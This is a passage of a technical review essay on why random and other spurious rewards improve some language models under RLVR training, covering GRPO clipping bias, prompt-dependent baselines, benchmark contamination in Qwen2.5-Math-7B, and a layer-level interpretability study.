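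In the reverse test, Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing "python". Format rewards then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which fits the idea that they had worked mainly by encouraging code. Wrong-answer rewards still helped just as much on MATH-500, though less on AMC and AIME, and ground-truth rewards also kept producing gains, so code only partly explains the effects of those two rewards. The fine-tuned OLMo2-7B-SFT used code in 98.0% of its answers, and used it badly. Format and wrong-answer rewards alone had made it worse, but when answers containing "python" earned no reward, it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively.

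They don't report this test for random rewards, and its result would be hard to interpret. If only answers without code could receive the random reward, it would no longer be random, because it would train the model to avoid code.

They also examined repetition, which is more common in the Qwen2.5-Math models than in Llama or OLMo. Rewarding any answer that didn't repeat the same string more than ten times improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, but did little for the other models. This may help explain why the model improved on questions where it never used code.

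This evidence supports a modest account of the random-reward gain, in which training made the model do more often what it could already do, and that happened to be useful for this model. It doesn't explain why random rewards would shift the model toward code and away from ordinary language. The June paper proposed clipping as a cause and left the exact mechanism to future work. The revised version by Shao and colleagues explains the gain mainly by clipping, but Chen and colleagues, who repeated the random-reward setup over several runs, dispute this explanation.

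It is unclear how far this account extends to larger runs. Lambert notes in the Interconnects post that academic RLVR runs use far less compute than those at the leading labs, and he expects reinforcement learning at the labs' scale to teach models new behavior.

### Was the starting score too low?

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a different objection soon after the first release. They reviewed seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including the one by Shao and colleagues, and argued that most had understated how good the models were before this training. Simple changes to the prompt, answer format or sampling settings could raise the starting score. If so, part of the reported gain may only make up for a poor test setup. An independent re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, about 15 points above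 the starting score that Shao and colleagues used.

A higher starting score doesn't by itself show that training achieved less, because a better test setup might raise the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and didn't retest the trained models. They concede that some of their comparisons are not entirely fair, because Qwen's official scores come from prompts with a few worked examples. A narrower form of their objection still stands. If a different prompt achieves the same improvement, the improvement is weak evidence of better reasoning. They asked researchers to publish trained models and individual answers so that others could check.

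The June paper contains the best evidence on this point, and it largely supports them. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five prompts:

| Prompt | MATH-500 accuracy | Answers in a readable format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (from another RLVR project) | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Sober (from Hochlehnert and colleagues) | 61.6% | 93.1% |
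| Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The best prompt was a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" dummy text. In a follow-up post, the Spurious Rewards team describe it as a 19.4-point improvement without training. It leaves the untrained model only two points behind the one trained for 300 steps with random rewards, a gap that could easily be chance on a 500-question test. Not every irrelevant prompt helps, and the team singled this one out because it did.

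Answer formatting explains some of the differences between prompts. With the default prompt, about 21% of answers were in a format the checker couldn't read. If it had read them and they were as accurate as the rest, the score would have been about 63%. But the "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default and still scored higher, so the prompt must also affect how the model solves problems.

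Shao and colleagues also repeated the training with each prompt. Runs with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended at similar scores despite their different starting points. A better prompt therefore leaves less for training to add, and it shrinks the gain from random rewards by a larger proportion than the gain from correct ones. If the two SimpleRL-Zoo runs had ended at the same scores as the default runs after 300 steps, ground-truth rewards would have added 15.3 points to the starting score of 63.2%, and random rewards would have added 7.6. The gain from random rewards would then be 50% of the gain from ground-truth rewards instead of 74%, even though the final scores were the same.

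The 7.7-point gap between the two trained models would stay the same, because the starting score cancels out. The gap is therefore a safer estimate of what rewarding correct answers added than either model's before-and-after gain, though a different test prompt could still change it. In their ICML summary, Shao and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, using spurious-reward runs as diagnostic controls and testing several model families.

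## Why random rewards move a model at all

Because the advantages from random rewards average to zero, GRPO's average update would also be zero without clipping. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores rose substantially when it was trained on random rewards. One possible reason is that some part of the algorithm pushes the model in the same direction regardless of which answers are rewarded. The other is that training was a random walk, in which each update goes in an arbitrary direction, and the model happened to end up with higher scores.

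One control run can be enough to detect a strong pull, because the pull changes every control model in the same way. But a random walk changes each model differently, so the result of one run is little help in predicting the next.

### How clipping could create a pull

GRPO usually updates the weights several times on one round of rollouts, eight times in the runs by Shao and colleagues. From the second update on, the current model differs from the one that wrote the rollouts. GRPO tracks this for each token with a ratio ρ, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. With no KL penalty, as in these runs, GRPO maximizes

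$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)\right]$$

where A is the rollout's advantage and ε sets the clipping range. Shao and colleagues used 0.2, so the clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. The minimum then selects the smaller of the two products. If that product contains a replaced ratio, it no longer depends on the weights, and the token adds nothing to the gradient. This happens only when a token has already moved more than 20% in the direction that its advantage favors.

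| Token's ratio | Effect of a positive advantage | Effect of a negative advantage | Average over coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | up | none | up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | up | down | none |
| Above 1.2 | none | down | down |

Shao and colleagues call the average in the last column the clipping bias. It pushes any token that has left the clipping range back toward it. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives the same result for coin-toss rewards. The bias is absent from the first update of each round, when every ratio is 1. More generally, *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) notes that clipping has no effect while the model stays close enough to the one that generated the rollouts.

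So far, this push favors no particular behavior. The tilt toward likely tokens arises because a probability can't exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which it can never reach, so the clipping bias never pushes it down. The bias can still push it up if its probability falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, and the bias can push it back from either side. In one round, rewards can raise the first token's probability to 1 but stop raising the second's at 0.024.

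Shao and colleagues hypothesize that, over many rounds, this bias makes a model do more of what it already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes writing code, which improves its answers. Other models have different tendencies, so the bias may not help them. The idea builds on earlier work with correct rewards. Nathan Lambert recounts in the Interconnects post that the developers of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, had found that the upper limit makes it hard to increase the probability of unlikely tokens, and had proposed raising the limit.

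The limit is less strict than the example suggests, because it applies separately to each round. A token whose probability grew 20% per round would go from 0.02 to above 0.85 in 21 rounds. Clipping therefore slows the rise of unlikely tokens but doesn't prevent it.

### Three ways to remove clipping

If clipping causes the gain, removing it should remove the gain. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways: deleting the clipping step from the code, enlarging the update batch from 128 to all 1,024 rollouts, or reducing each round to eight questions, which gives 128 rollouts. The last two methods leave only one update per round, so every ratio is 1 and clipping can't occur.

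With clipping, the score rose by about 21 points, and both code use and the average token probability increased. Without clipping, the average token probability stayed roughly constant, and 650 training steps did not reliably raise scores or code use.

They then repeated the runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the coin tosses and other random choices. The gains were consistent with clipping, but without it there was no meaningful gain on average. How much the runs without clipping varied depended on how it was removed. Runs with one update per round stayed within a stable range, while runs with clipping deleted from the code varied enormously, and some reached high accuracy.

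The stable runs are weaker evidence than they look, because they made only an eighth as many updates as the standard run. A 650-step run with one update per round makes 650 updates, which the standard run completes in about 81 steps. Random rewards work slowly, so the one-update runs may have been too short to show an effect. Deleting the clipping step is the only method that keeps the number of updates equal, and some models still improved with it. A single run can therefore improve without clipping, though clipping may make a gain more likely.

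### Other algorithms under random rewards

*Heuristics Considered Harmful* (Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses random rewards to compare four algorithms. Two, RLOO and REBEL, closely follow the true policy gradient, the direction that most increases expected reward. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward. REBEL adjusts the model so that the difference in log-probability between two answers matches the difference in their rewards. The other two, PPO and GRPO, add clipping. PPO also uses a learned estimate of the expected reward, which GRPO replaces with the group's average reward.

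In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on MATH, a collection of competition problems. RLOO and REBEL improved its performance only when the rewards were correct, and left it flat when they were random. Under random rewards, PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably in either direction. GRPO, for example, raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

Oertell and colleagues attribute the changes under random rewards to the ways PPO and GRPO depart from the true gradient, including clipping and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The division can't push the model in one direction on average when rewards are fair coin tosses, because the resulting advantages are symmetric around zero, as Chen and colleagues prove. That leaves clipping as the main candidate. But a strong push from clipping would have moved both GRPO seeds the same way, and they moved in opposite directions.

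Their second experiment gives better evidence of a pull toward likely choices. It uses a two-armed bandit, a toy problem with two choices that give the same reward on average. GRPO drifted toward whichever choice was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method, did not. The pull thus appears even where there is no language or reasoning to explain it, but the toy problem can't show how strong it is in a model with billions of weights.

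The language-model results of Oertell and colleagues are hard to compare with those of Shao and colleagues. As Chen and colleagues point out, Oertell and colleagues used a learning rate one-fifth as large, half the batch size, a different training set and a limit of 1,024 tokens per rollout. Chen and colleagues also say that Shao and colleagues omitted the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. That claim seems to be mistaken, since the default prompt listed in the June paper contains the instruction.

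Models usually learn nothing from uninformative rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs that assign rewards. Theory predicts that a model will drift aimlessly when the reward carries no information, and a code generation experiment found no learning under that condition. In a mathematics experiment, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 when the rewards were inverted for 40% of the questions. At 50%, where the correct and inverted rewards balance, it learned nothing. The large gain of Qwen2.5-Math-7B under random rewards is therefore an exception that needs an explanation specific to that model.

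### Is the effect of clipping large enough?

Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) copied the main training settings of Shao and colleagues and measured how often clipping occurred. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

They then calculated how much such rare clipping could matter. They split the objective into a raw part N, its value without clipping, and a correction C, the change caused by the upper limit. Leaving out two small terms, their bound is

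$$\frac{\mathbb{E}|C|}{\mathbb{E}|N|} \;\lesssim\; \frac{M\,\Delta\,\sqrt{p}}{\mathbb{E}|A|}$$

Here p = 0.001 is the share of tokens above the limit, M is the largest possible advantage (3.75 for groups of 16), and E|A| is the average size of an advantage (0.967). Δ is the most by which a ratio can exceed 1.2, which Chen and colleagues put at 0.449. With these values, the correction is at most 5.5% of the raw part, or 5.8% with the omitted terms included. The raw part is therefore at least 17 times as large as the correction, and Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a different method and finds a compatible result, that clipping doesn't change the main term of the average drift when updates are small relative to the clipping range.

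The bound is weak because its value of Δ assumes that no token's probability is ever below one in a million. If the minimum were one in ten million, the same formula would no longer give a useful limit, and a model with a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens gives many of them tiny probabilities.

The bound also compares the sizes of the raw part and the correction, but the argument is about their averages. The raw part is large but averages to zero under random rewards, so a small correction that always points the same way can eventually outweigh it. Over n updates, the total from a constant push grows in proportion to n, while the total from random pushes of constant size grows only with √n. If the 17-to-1 ratio applied to the updates themselves and the whole correction pointed one way, the correction would catch up after about 17² ≈ 290 updates, or 37 rounds. A real correction would be less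 uniform and take longer, but a 300-step run contains 2,400 updates. The bound therefore shows that clipping contributes little to any single update, but it doesn't rule out a gradual effect over many updates.

The training runs are the stronger part of Chen and colleagues' case. Over repeated runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, performance sometimes declined with clipping and often improved without it, nearly the reverse of what Shao and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues also tried stricter clipping limits of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% on MATH-500 regardless of the limit. With smaller groups of eight rollouts, most runs improved but were less stable.

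Differences in software may explain part of the disagreement. Both teams also saw some unclipped runs succeed and others fail, and with so few runs, the difference between "occasionally" and "often" could easily be due to chance.

### More confident, but not more accurate

The teams agree that clipping makes the model more confident. Chen and colleagues measured this through entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer outputs. Under random rewards, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. This matches the token probabilities that Shao and colleagues recorded.

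A standard approximation predicts no change in entropy under random rewards, because the rewards are unrelated to how likely each answer was. Chen and colleagues show that this approximation omits both clipping and a smaller, second-order effect. Consider a model that chooses between two answers with probabilities β and 1 − β. Without clipping, the sign of the expected entropy change after one small update is opposite to that of

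$$\Phi = 1 + (1-2\beta)\,\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Φ is positive when β lies between 0.176 and 0.824, so a model split 60/40 tends to become more decided and one split 90/10 less decided. The team estimated Φ for real answers from 64 samples on each of 500 training questions. It was negative for 358 questions, which fits the rise in entropy when training without clipping. Clipping adds a term that lowers entropy.

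Greater confidence helps only if the model is confident in the right answers. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, which are harder than its usual training set. After 20 passes through the data with clipping, the model's entropy had fallen, meaning it had become more confident, but its accuracy had fluctuated with little improvement. Without clipping, accuracy improved in some runs on the same problems while entropy rose. Lower entropy is neither sufficient nor necessary for better accuracy.

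They regard clipping mainly as a safeguard against oversized updates. The clearest case is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 the gradients exploded and performance collapsed. With clipping, its score rose about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's did. The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes a related case with noisy but still informative rewards, where restoring clipping raised the score by about 6 points.

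### Do stronger models benefit more?

In place of clipping, Chen and colleagues propose a "reward misalignment" model, which concerns how often random rewards favor the wrong answers. Suppose that n of the G rollouts for a question are correct. With correct rewards, the rewards of those n rollouts would exceed the group average by a total of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards fall short of that total by an amount Δ, which the team calls damage (it is unrelated to the Δ in the clipping bound). They prove that

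$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

In a group of 16 answers, the expected damage falls from 4 when eight are correct to 1.75 when 14 are, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.66. The paper also shows that once most answers are correct, a shrinking share of the damage comes from groups with more wrongly rewarded answers than wrongly penalized ones. Strong models should therefore train more smoothly and be more likely to improve.

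Their other experiments broadly fit this prediction. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much as the 7B model. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the much larger QwQ-32B improved steadily at first on the AIME problems that were too hard for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that random rewards can help models outside the Qwen-Math family. QwQ-32B is a weak example, though, because the Qwen team also made it. The Llama result is stronger evidence, because Shao and colleagues had found that ordinary Llama models gained little or got worse.

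The formula can explain why some runs are smoother, but not why scores rise. The expected damage equals the total that correct rewards would have provided, so correct answers receive no net advantage on average, which is the puzzle the formula was meant to solve. The formula is also symmetric, so a model that gets four of 16 answers right has the same expected damage and variance as one that gets 12 right. Something else about the stronger models must help them. Results from Mao and colleagues also suggest this, since two models they trained on identical stored answers and rewards gained different amounts.

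### Telling a pull from a random walk

A systematic pull means that the average update is not zero, whereas the updates in a random walk vary but average to zero. If each update combines a constant pull m with random noise of standard deviation s, then after n updates a model has moved by about nm, give or take s√n. Averaging this movement over many seeds reduces the noise but not the pull.

A single run can't separate the two, and choosing the best result can make a random walk look like progress. Suppose a model starts at 50% and its score then rises or falls by 5 points, with equal probability, at each of four checkpoints. It learns nothing, but the gain that an experimenter can expect to report depends on which score they choose:

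| Score reported | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Final score of one run | 0 points |
| Best checkpoint of one run, including the start | 5.9 points |
| Best final score of four runs | 9.9 points |
| Best checkpoint of four runs | 12.3 points |

The best of several runs can be misleading, as an experiment by Mao and colleagues shows. They trained one OLMo model 16 times with random rewards, starting from 13.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems. The best run ended at 80.0%, but the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average, so the mean gain across all 16 was 4.5 points. Mao and colleagues report both the best result and the mean because they want to know what training can reach. For a control run, the mean and the spread matter more than the best result.

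Selection alone probably doesn't explain Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains. Shao and colleagues reported the smoothed score at the end of training, not the best checkpoint, and all four non-zero reward probabilities they tried produced gains of 15 to 20 points. If rises and falls were equally likely, all four runs would rise only one time in 16, and gains of such similar size would be even rarer.

A random walk through the weights can also raise the average score, even if nothing pushes the weights in a particular direction, because a change in the weights may raise the score more than the opposite change lowers it. If a model starts in an unusually poor state, most random changes may improve its score. This could be true of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its default prompt, since even adding dummy Latin text to the prompt improved its score. It would explain why unclipped runs sometimes succeed and why the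 successful runs in both studies end near 70%. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by adding random changes of matching size to the weights.

On the present evidence, clipping reliably makes the model more confident. Whether it also causes much of the gain in accuracy remains unsettled.

### What a random-reward control needs to report

A random-reward result is hard to interpret if the algorithm isn't named, because RLOO and GRPO can behave differently on the same random rewards. The clipping range matters too, and so does the share of tokens that clipping affected, because two runs with a range of 0.2 can differ greatly in how often they reach its limits.

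Experimenters should also state how many updates they made per round of rollouts. Making eight updates instead of one makes clipping possible, but it also gives the model eight times as many chances to change. If the control and the target run differ in this number, a difference between the models may not come from the rewards.

Because final scores vary across seeds, a control needs several runs, all stopped at a step chosen in advance. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, estimating the mean gain to within 5 points at roughly 95% confidence takes about 16 runs. Few academic teams can afford that many. With three or four runs, they can at least publish every result and avoid treating the average as precise.

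Two control models may have moved equally far from the starting weights but in unrelated directions, so distance alone can't show whether training pulls them the same way. The cosine similarity between their weight changes can help show this. If the updates form a pure random walk, the similarity should average close to zero across pairs of seeds, provided each run has its own coin tosses and question order. A clearly positive average would mean that the runs share a pull, whether or not it affects the score.

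## Memorized benchmark answers and their trace inside the model

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, but the pretraining data may have included test questions or their solutions. This contamination would explain why random rewards improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 so much when Llama and OLMo gain little. If training mainly makes stored solutions easier to recall, the gain from random rewards is not evidence of better reasoning, and some of the gain from correct rewards may also come from recall.

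### Completing a problem from its opening

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for contamination by giving models the first part of each problem and letting them continue it. A model that has never seen the problem will usually write a different plausible ending. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.60% of cases, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. Given only the first 40%, Qwen still completed 39.2% of the problems.

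| Problems completed exactly from the first 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These rates roughly follow the gains from random rewards, which were large on MATH-500, smaller on AIME 2024 and close to zero on AIME 2025. The newer Qwen3 models show the same pattern, with Qwen3-8B-Base completing 32.0% of MATH-500.

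The test is strong evidence that Qwen's pretraining data contained MATH-500 questions, but weaker evidence that the model stores the answers. Wu and colleagues also gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the continuation contained the correct answer. It did for 53.6% of questions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4% with Llama3.1-8B. But that Llama model gets only 1.6% right when it sees the whole question, so its low score means little. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairer comparison, correctly answered 43.6% of full questions and 15.0% of truncated ones, about a third as many.

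Qwen could also have rebuilt the question from memory and then solved it. Suppose it solved 72.2% of the problems it completed, its usual rate, and kept a third of that accuracy on the others, as Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did. It would then answer about 51% of the truncated problems, close to the 53.6% observed. The estimate is rough because the problems it remembers may be easier than the rest, but it leaves little of the observed accuracy that only stored answers could explain. Wu and colleagues note that many of Qwen's continuations include coherent working and even Python code, and suggest that the pretraining data paired the problems with detailed solutions. If so, memory and the code habit that Shao and colleagues described are partly the same thing.

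The base model scored 72.2% without its chat template, the markers that format a question as a turn in a conversation, and 50.6% with it. A base model has not been trained on such conversations, so Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from the model getting used to the template. The 72.2% is also slightly above the 70.8% that Shao and colleagues reached with random rewards, so before any reinforcement learning, Qwen could already use whatever it had memorized of MATH-500.

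### Newly generated arithmetic

If recall causes the gain from random rewards, the gain should disappear on unpublished problems. Wu and colleagues wrote RandomCalculation to generate such problems. It starts from whole numbers between 0 and 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, then repeatedly joins two expressions by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. They generated 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of either 5 or 10 steps and kept the other 300 of that length for testing.

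Many answers are long decimals, so a reward for exact matches would almost never be paid. They used a graded reward instead, where *a* is the model's answer, *b* the true one and ε a tiny constant that avoids division by zero:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

One of their 5-step problems has the answer 8586.00036544592. An answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, and an answer of 8500 still earns 0.495.

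With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and passed the best score that the untrained model had reached in 16 attempts per problem. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced marginal gains on 5-step problems, which Wu and colleagues attributed to the model learning the answer format. These gains mostly disappeared on 10-step problems. With inverted rewards, which are higher for worse answers, performance collapsed. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell below its starting level under the spurious rewards and never passed its own best-of-16 score, even with correct rewards.

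Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the MATH-500 gains, because if Qwen's general strength in mathematics were responsible, random rewards should have helped on RandomCalculation too. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the RandomCalculation problems are both new and different in kind from those in MATH-500. They require long decimal arithmetic without a tool, so a habit of writing code without running it can help little. The reward and the training set were also different. A fairer test would use new problems as close as possible to MATH-500 in style and difficulty.

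Wu and colleagues also compared the model's answers before and after training, using a measure of overlapping text in which identical answers score 1:

| Overlap with the untrained model's answers | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.555 | 0.601 |
| RandomCalculation, 5 steps | 0.225 | 0.247 |
| RandomCalculation, 10 steps | 0.193 | 0.251 |

They take the high overlap on MATH-500 as a sign that random rewards made the model retrieve memorized answers. But the overlap is almost as high with correct rewards, so most of the contrast is between the two sets of problems. On MATH-500 alone, the random-reward run changed the model's answers slightly less than the correct-reward run did.

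One proposed explanation is that clipping retrieves memorized answers, because it favors tokens that are already likely. In a sample of 100 MATH-500 problems, the numbers that mattered for the answer had high probabilities both before and after random-reward training, while in 10-step arithmetic the probabilities were more scattered. But a model also assigns high probability to a number it has just worked out, so high probability alone doesn't show that an answer was memorized.

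### Gains without leaked questions

The best evidence against a pure contamination account comes from a separate team. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, propose that random rewards help when a model can already do the task, whether or not it has seen the test. They call this model-task alignment and measure it by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model gets c of n sampled answers right, the estimate for that problem is

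$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model that answers a problem correctly in two of 16 samples has a pass@1 of 12.5% but a pass@4 of 45%. It can solve the problem but often doesn't, so training can make it do so more often.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several rewards, using DAPO instead of standard GRPO. They tested the models on mathematics and on logic, including KOR-Bench, a collection of puzzles designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Each problem in its Operation section defines an unfamiliar operation for the model to apply. The completion test showed no contamination in this section, as neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B completed any of the problems, even when given the first 80% of each.

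| Accuracy | Before | Random rewards | Format rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 37.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, Counterfactual (also KOR-Bench) | 17.2% | 30.8% | 21.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 55.3% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 45.2% | 32.7% | 44.4% | 62.7% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 68.8% | 76.0% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 38.6% |

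Random rewards raised the Operation score by 26.4 points for Qwen and 8.8 for Llama, about half of what each gained from correct rewards. Memorized test questions can't be the reason. Llama gained almost as much from format rewards as from random ones, so it may simply have learned to present its answers better. That explanation is less likely for Qwen, which gained much more from random rewards than from format rewards.

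Alignment is harder to measure than contamination. Qwen started with a higher score on BBH than on Operation, yet random rewards lowered its BBH score and raised its Operation score. The team classes BBH as weakly aligned and Operation as strongly aligned, so first-try accuracy evidently doesn't capture what they mean by alignment. Random rewards also raised Qwen's score by 8.7 points on SynLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles on which it started at 1.5% and which they also class as weakly aligned. The completion test is limited too, because it detects only questions that the model can recite and could miss training on many similar ones.

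Other results also suggest that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards. Mao and colleagues found such gains on newly generated problems, and Chen and colleagues found them in a distilled Llama model and in QwQ-32B. The Llama result is weaker evidence because, as Chen and colleagues note, both the distilled model's base model and its teacher model show signs of MATH-500 contamination.

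In their survey, Gupta and Joshi list contamination, clipping and model strength as competing explanations and consider the question open. They also found that 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so the answer also matters for research that doesn't use random rewards.

### What the internal study compared

A model's outputs may not reveal whether it recalled an answer or worked it out. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (ICML 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for the difference inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the activation at each token separately. Yan and colleagues propose that spurious rewards activate an "Anchor-Adapter" circuit, in which the MLPs in layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a memorized answer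 and the layers from 21 onward adapt the model's internal representation to it.

They took their trained model from Shao and colleagues, who had trained several with different rewards. They state that they used the wrong-answer reward for the perplexity analysis, and they also used it for their comparison models. For the patching, weight replacement and steering described below, they refer only to a "spurious" model, which by their definition could have been trained with random, format or wrong-answer rewards.

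A reward for wrong answers still carries information, so a change inside this model could come from what the model learned from the reward. The results may therefore not hold for random rewards.

More importantly, Yan and colleagues didn't run any of the internal analyses on a model trained with correct rewards, so everything they found might also appear in ordinary RLVR. They include correct rewards only in a comparison of LiveMathBench scores, where they report that mostly the same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards. They attribute those gains to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

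### Perplexity on answers and on full text

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For an answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, that follows a prompt X, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\right)$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower values mean better prediction.

Yan and colleagues measured perplexity at steps 0, 50, 100 and 150 of wrong-answer training. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity fell on the correct answers but rose on the full text, while both rose for Llama and OLMo. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high throughout. They call Qwen's opposite changes on MATH-500 a paradox and interpret them as a sign of memorization, in which the model loses general language skill as it learns a shortcut from question to answer.

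The comparisons with Llama, OLMo and LiveMathBench show that the pattern isn't an inevitable effect of wrong-answer training, but they can't show that it is specific to memorization, because Llama and OLMo also failed to improve at mathematics. Any training that makes a model better at reaching the right answers could lower its perplexity on them. RLVR also rewards answers and never trains the model to predict the questions, so the model's perplexity on question text may well rise whatever the reward. The same measurement on a model trained with correct rewards would test both points.

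### Patching and replacing layers

To find which layers matter, Yan and colleagues copied activations from the spuriously trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this restored. Copying MLP outputs restored more accuracy than copying attention outputs. Recovery was high from the early layers through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.

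So patching identifies a change between layers 20 and 21, but it doesn't single out layers 18 to 20, which are only the end of a long plateau. Yan and colleagues chose those layers partly because another measure, described below, starts to rise there.

Llama and OLMo showed no comparable recovery, but training had barely raised their accuracy, so there was little gain to restore. Qwen3-8B is a better comparison because it shows signs of contamination and improved substantially under spurious rewards. Its patching results still resembled those of Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues suggest that its memorization is weaker, but the result could equally mean that a model can make such gains without this circuit.

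The claim that layers 21 and 22 changed most during training rests on a different test. Yan and colleagues replaced an MLP's three weight matrices one at a time, two with a matrix filled with the original's average value and the third with a random matrix of the same size. They measured how much each replacement changed the model's predictions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. For two of the matrices, the divergence peaked at layers 21 and 22.

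This shows how much the model's output depends on a matrix, not how much training changed that matrix, because both outputs come from the same trained model, once intact and once damaged. The untrained model might have the same peak. In Llama and OLMo the divergence rose steadily through the layers instead, and in Qwen3-8B it peaked at layer 33. These differences could reflect how each model family is built. To measure change between stages, Yan and colleagues could have compared each layer's weights before and after training, or run the replacement test on both models and subtracted the results.

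Their reset experiments do compare stages. They put the untrained model's MLP weights back into some layers of the trained model, then tested it on questions that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards, which they treat as leaked. On MinervaMath, the results were:

| MLP weights used | Accuracy on questions treated as leaked |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50% |
| Spuriously trained model | 88% |
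| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 78% |
| Untrained, with only layers 18–20 trained | 42% |
| Untrained, with only layers 21–22 trained | 32% |
| Untrained, with only layers 18–22 trained | 46% |

On MATH-500, resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy from 98% to 86%, and resetting layers 21 and 22 lowered it to 92%, so both groups of layers contribute to the gain. The proposed circuit spans these layers, but transplanting all five into the untrained model made it slightly worse on MinervaMath, so the gain must also depend on changes elsewhere.

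All these percentages are multiples of two, which suggests about 50 questions per group. In that case, the difference between resetting layers 18 to 20 and resetting layers 21 and 22 is three questions on each benchmark. Yan and colleagues reset only these two sets of layers, so it is unclear whether resetting any other three layers would have had as large an effect. They repeated the test on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, where resetting layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on 38 questions from 39.5% to 2.6%. That supports the idea that these layers matter in a second model, although such a steep fall may also mean that mixing weights from two stages breaks the small model.

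### One question, layer by layer

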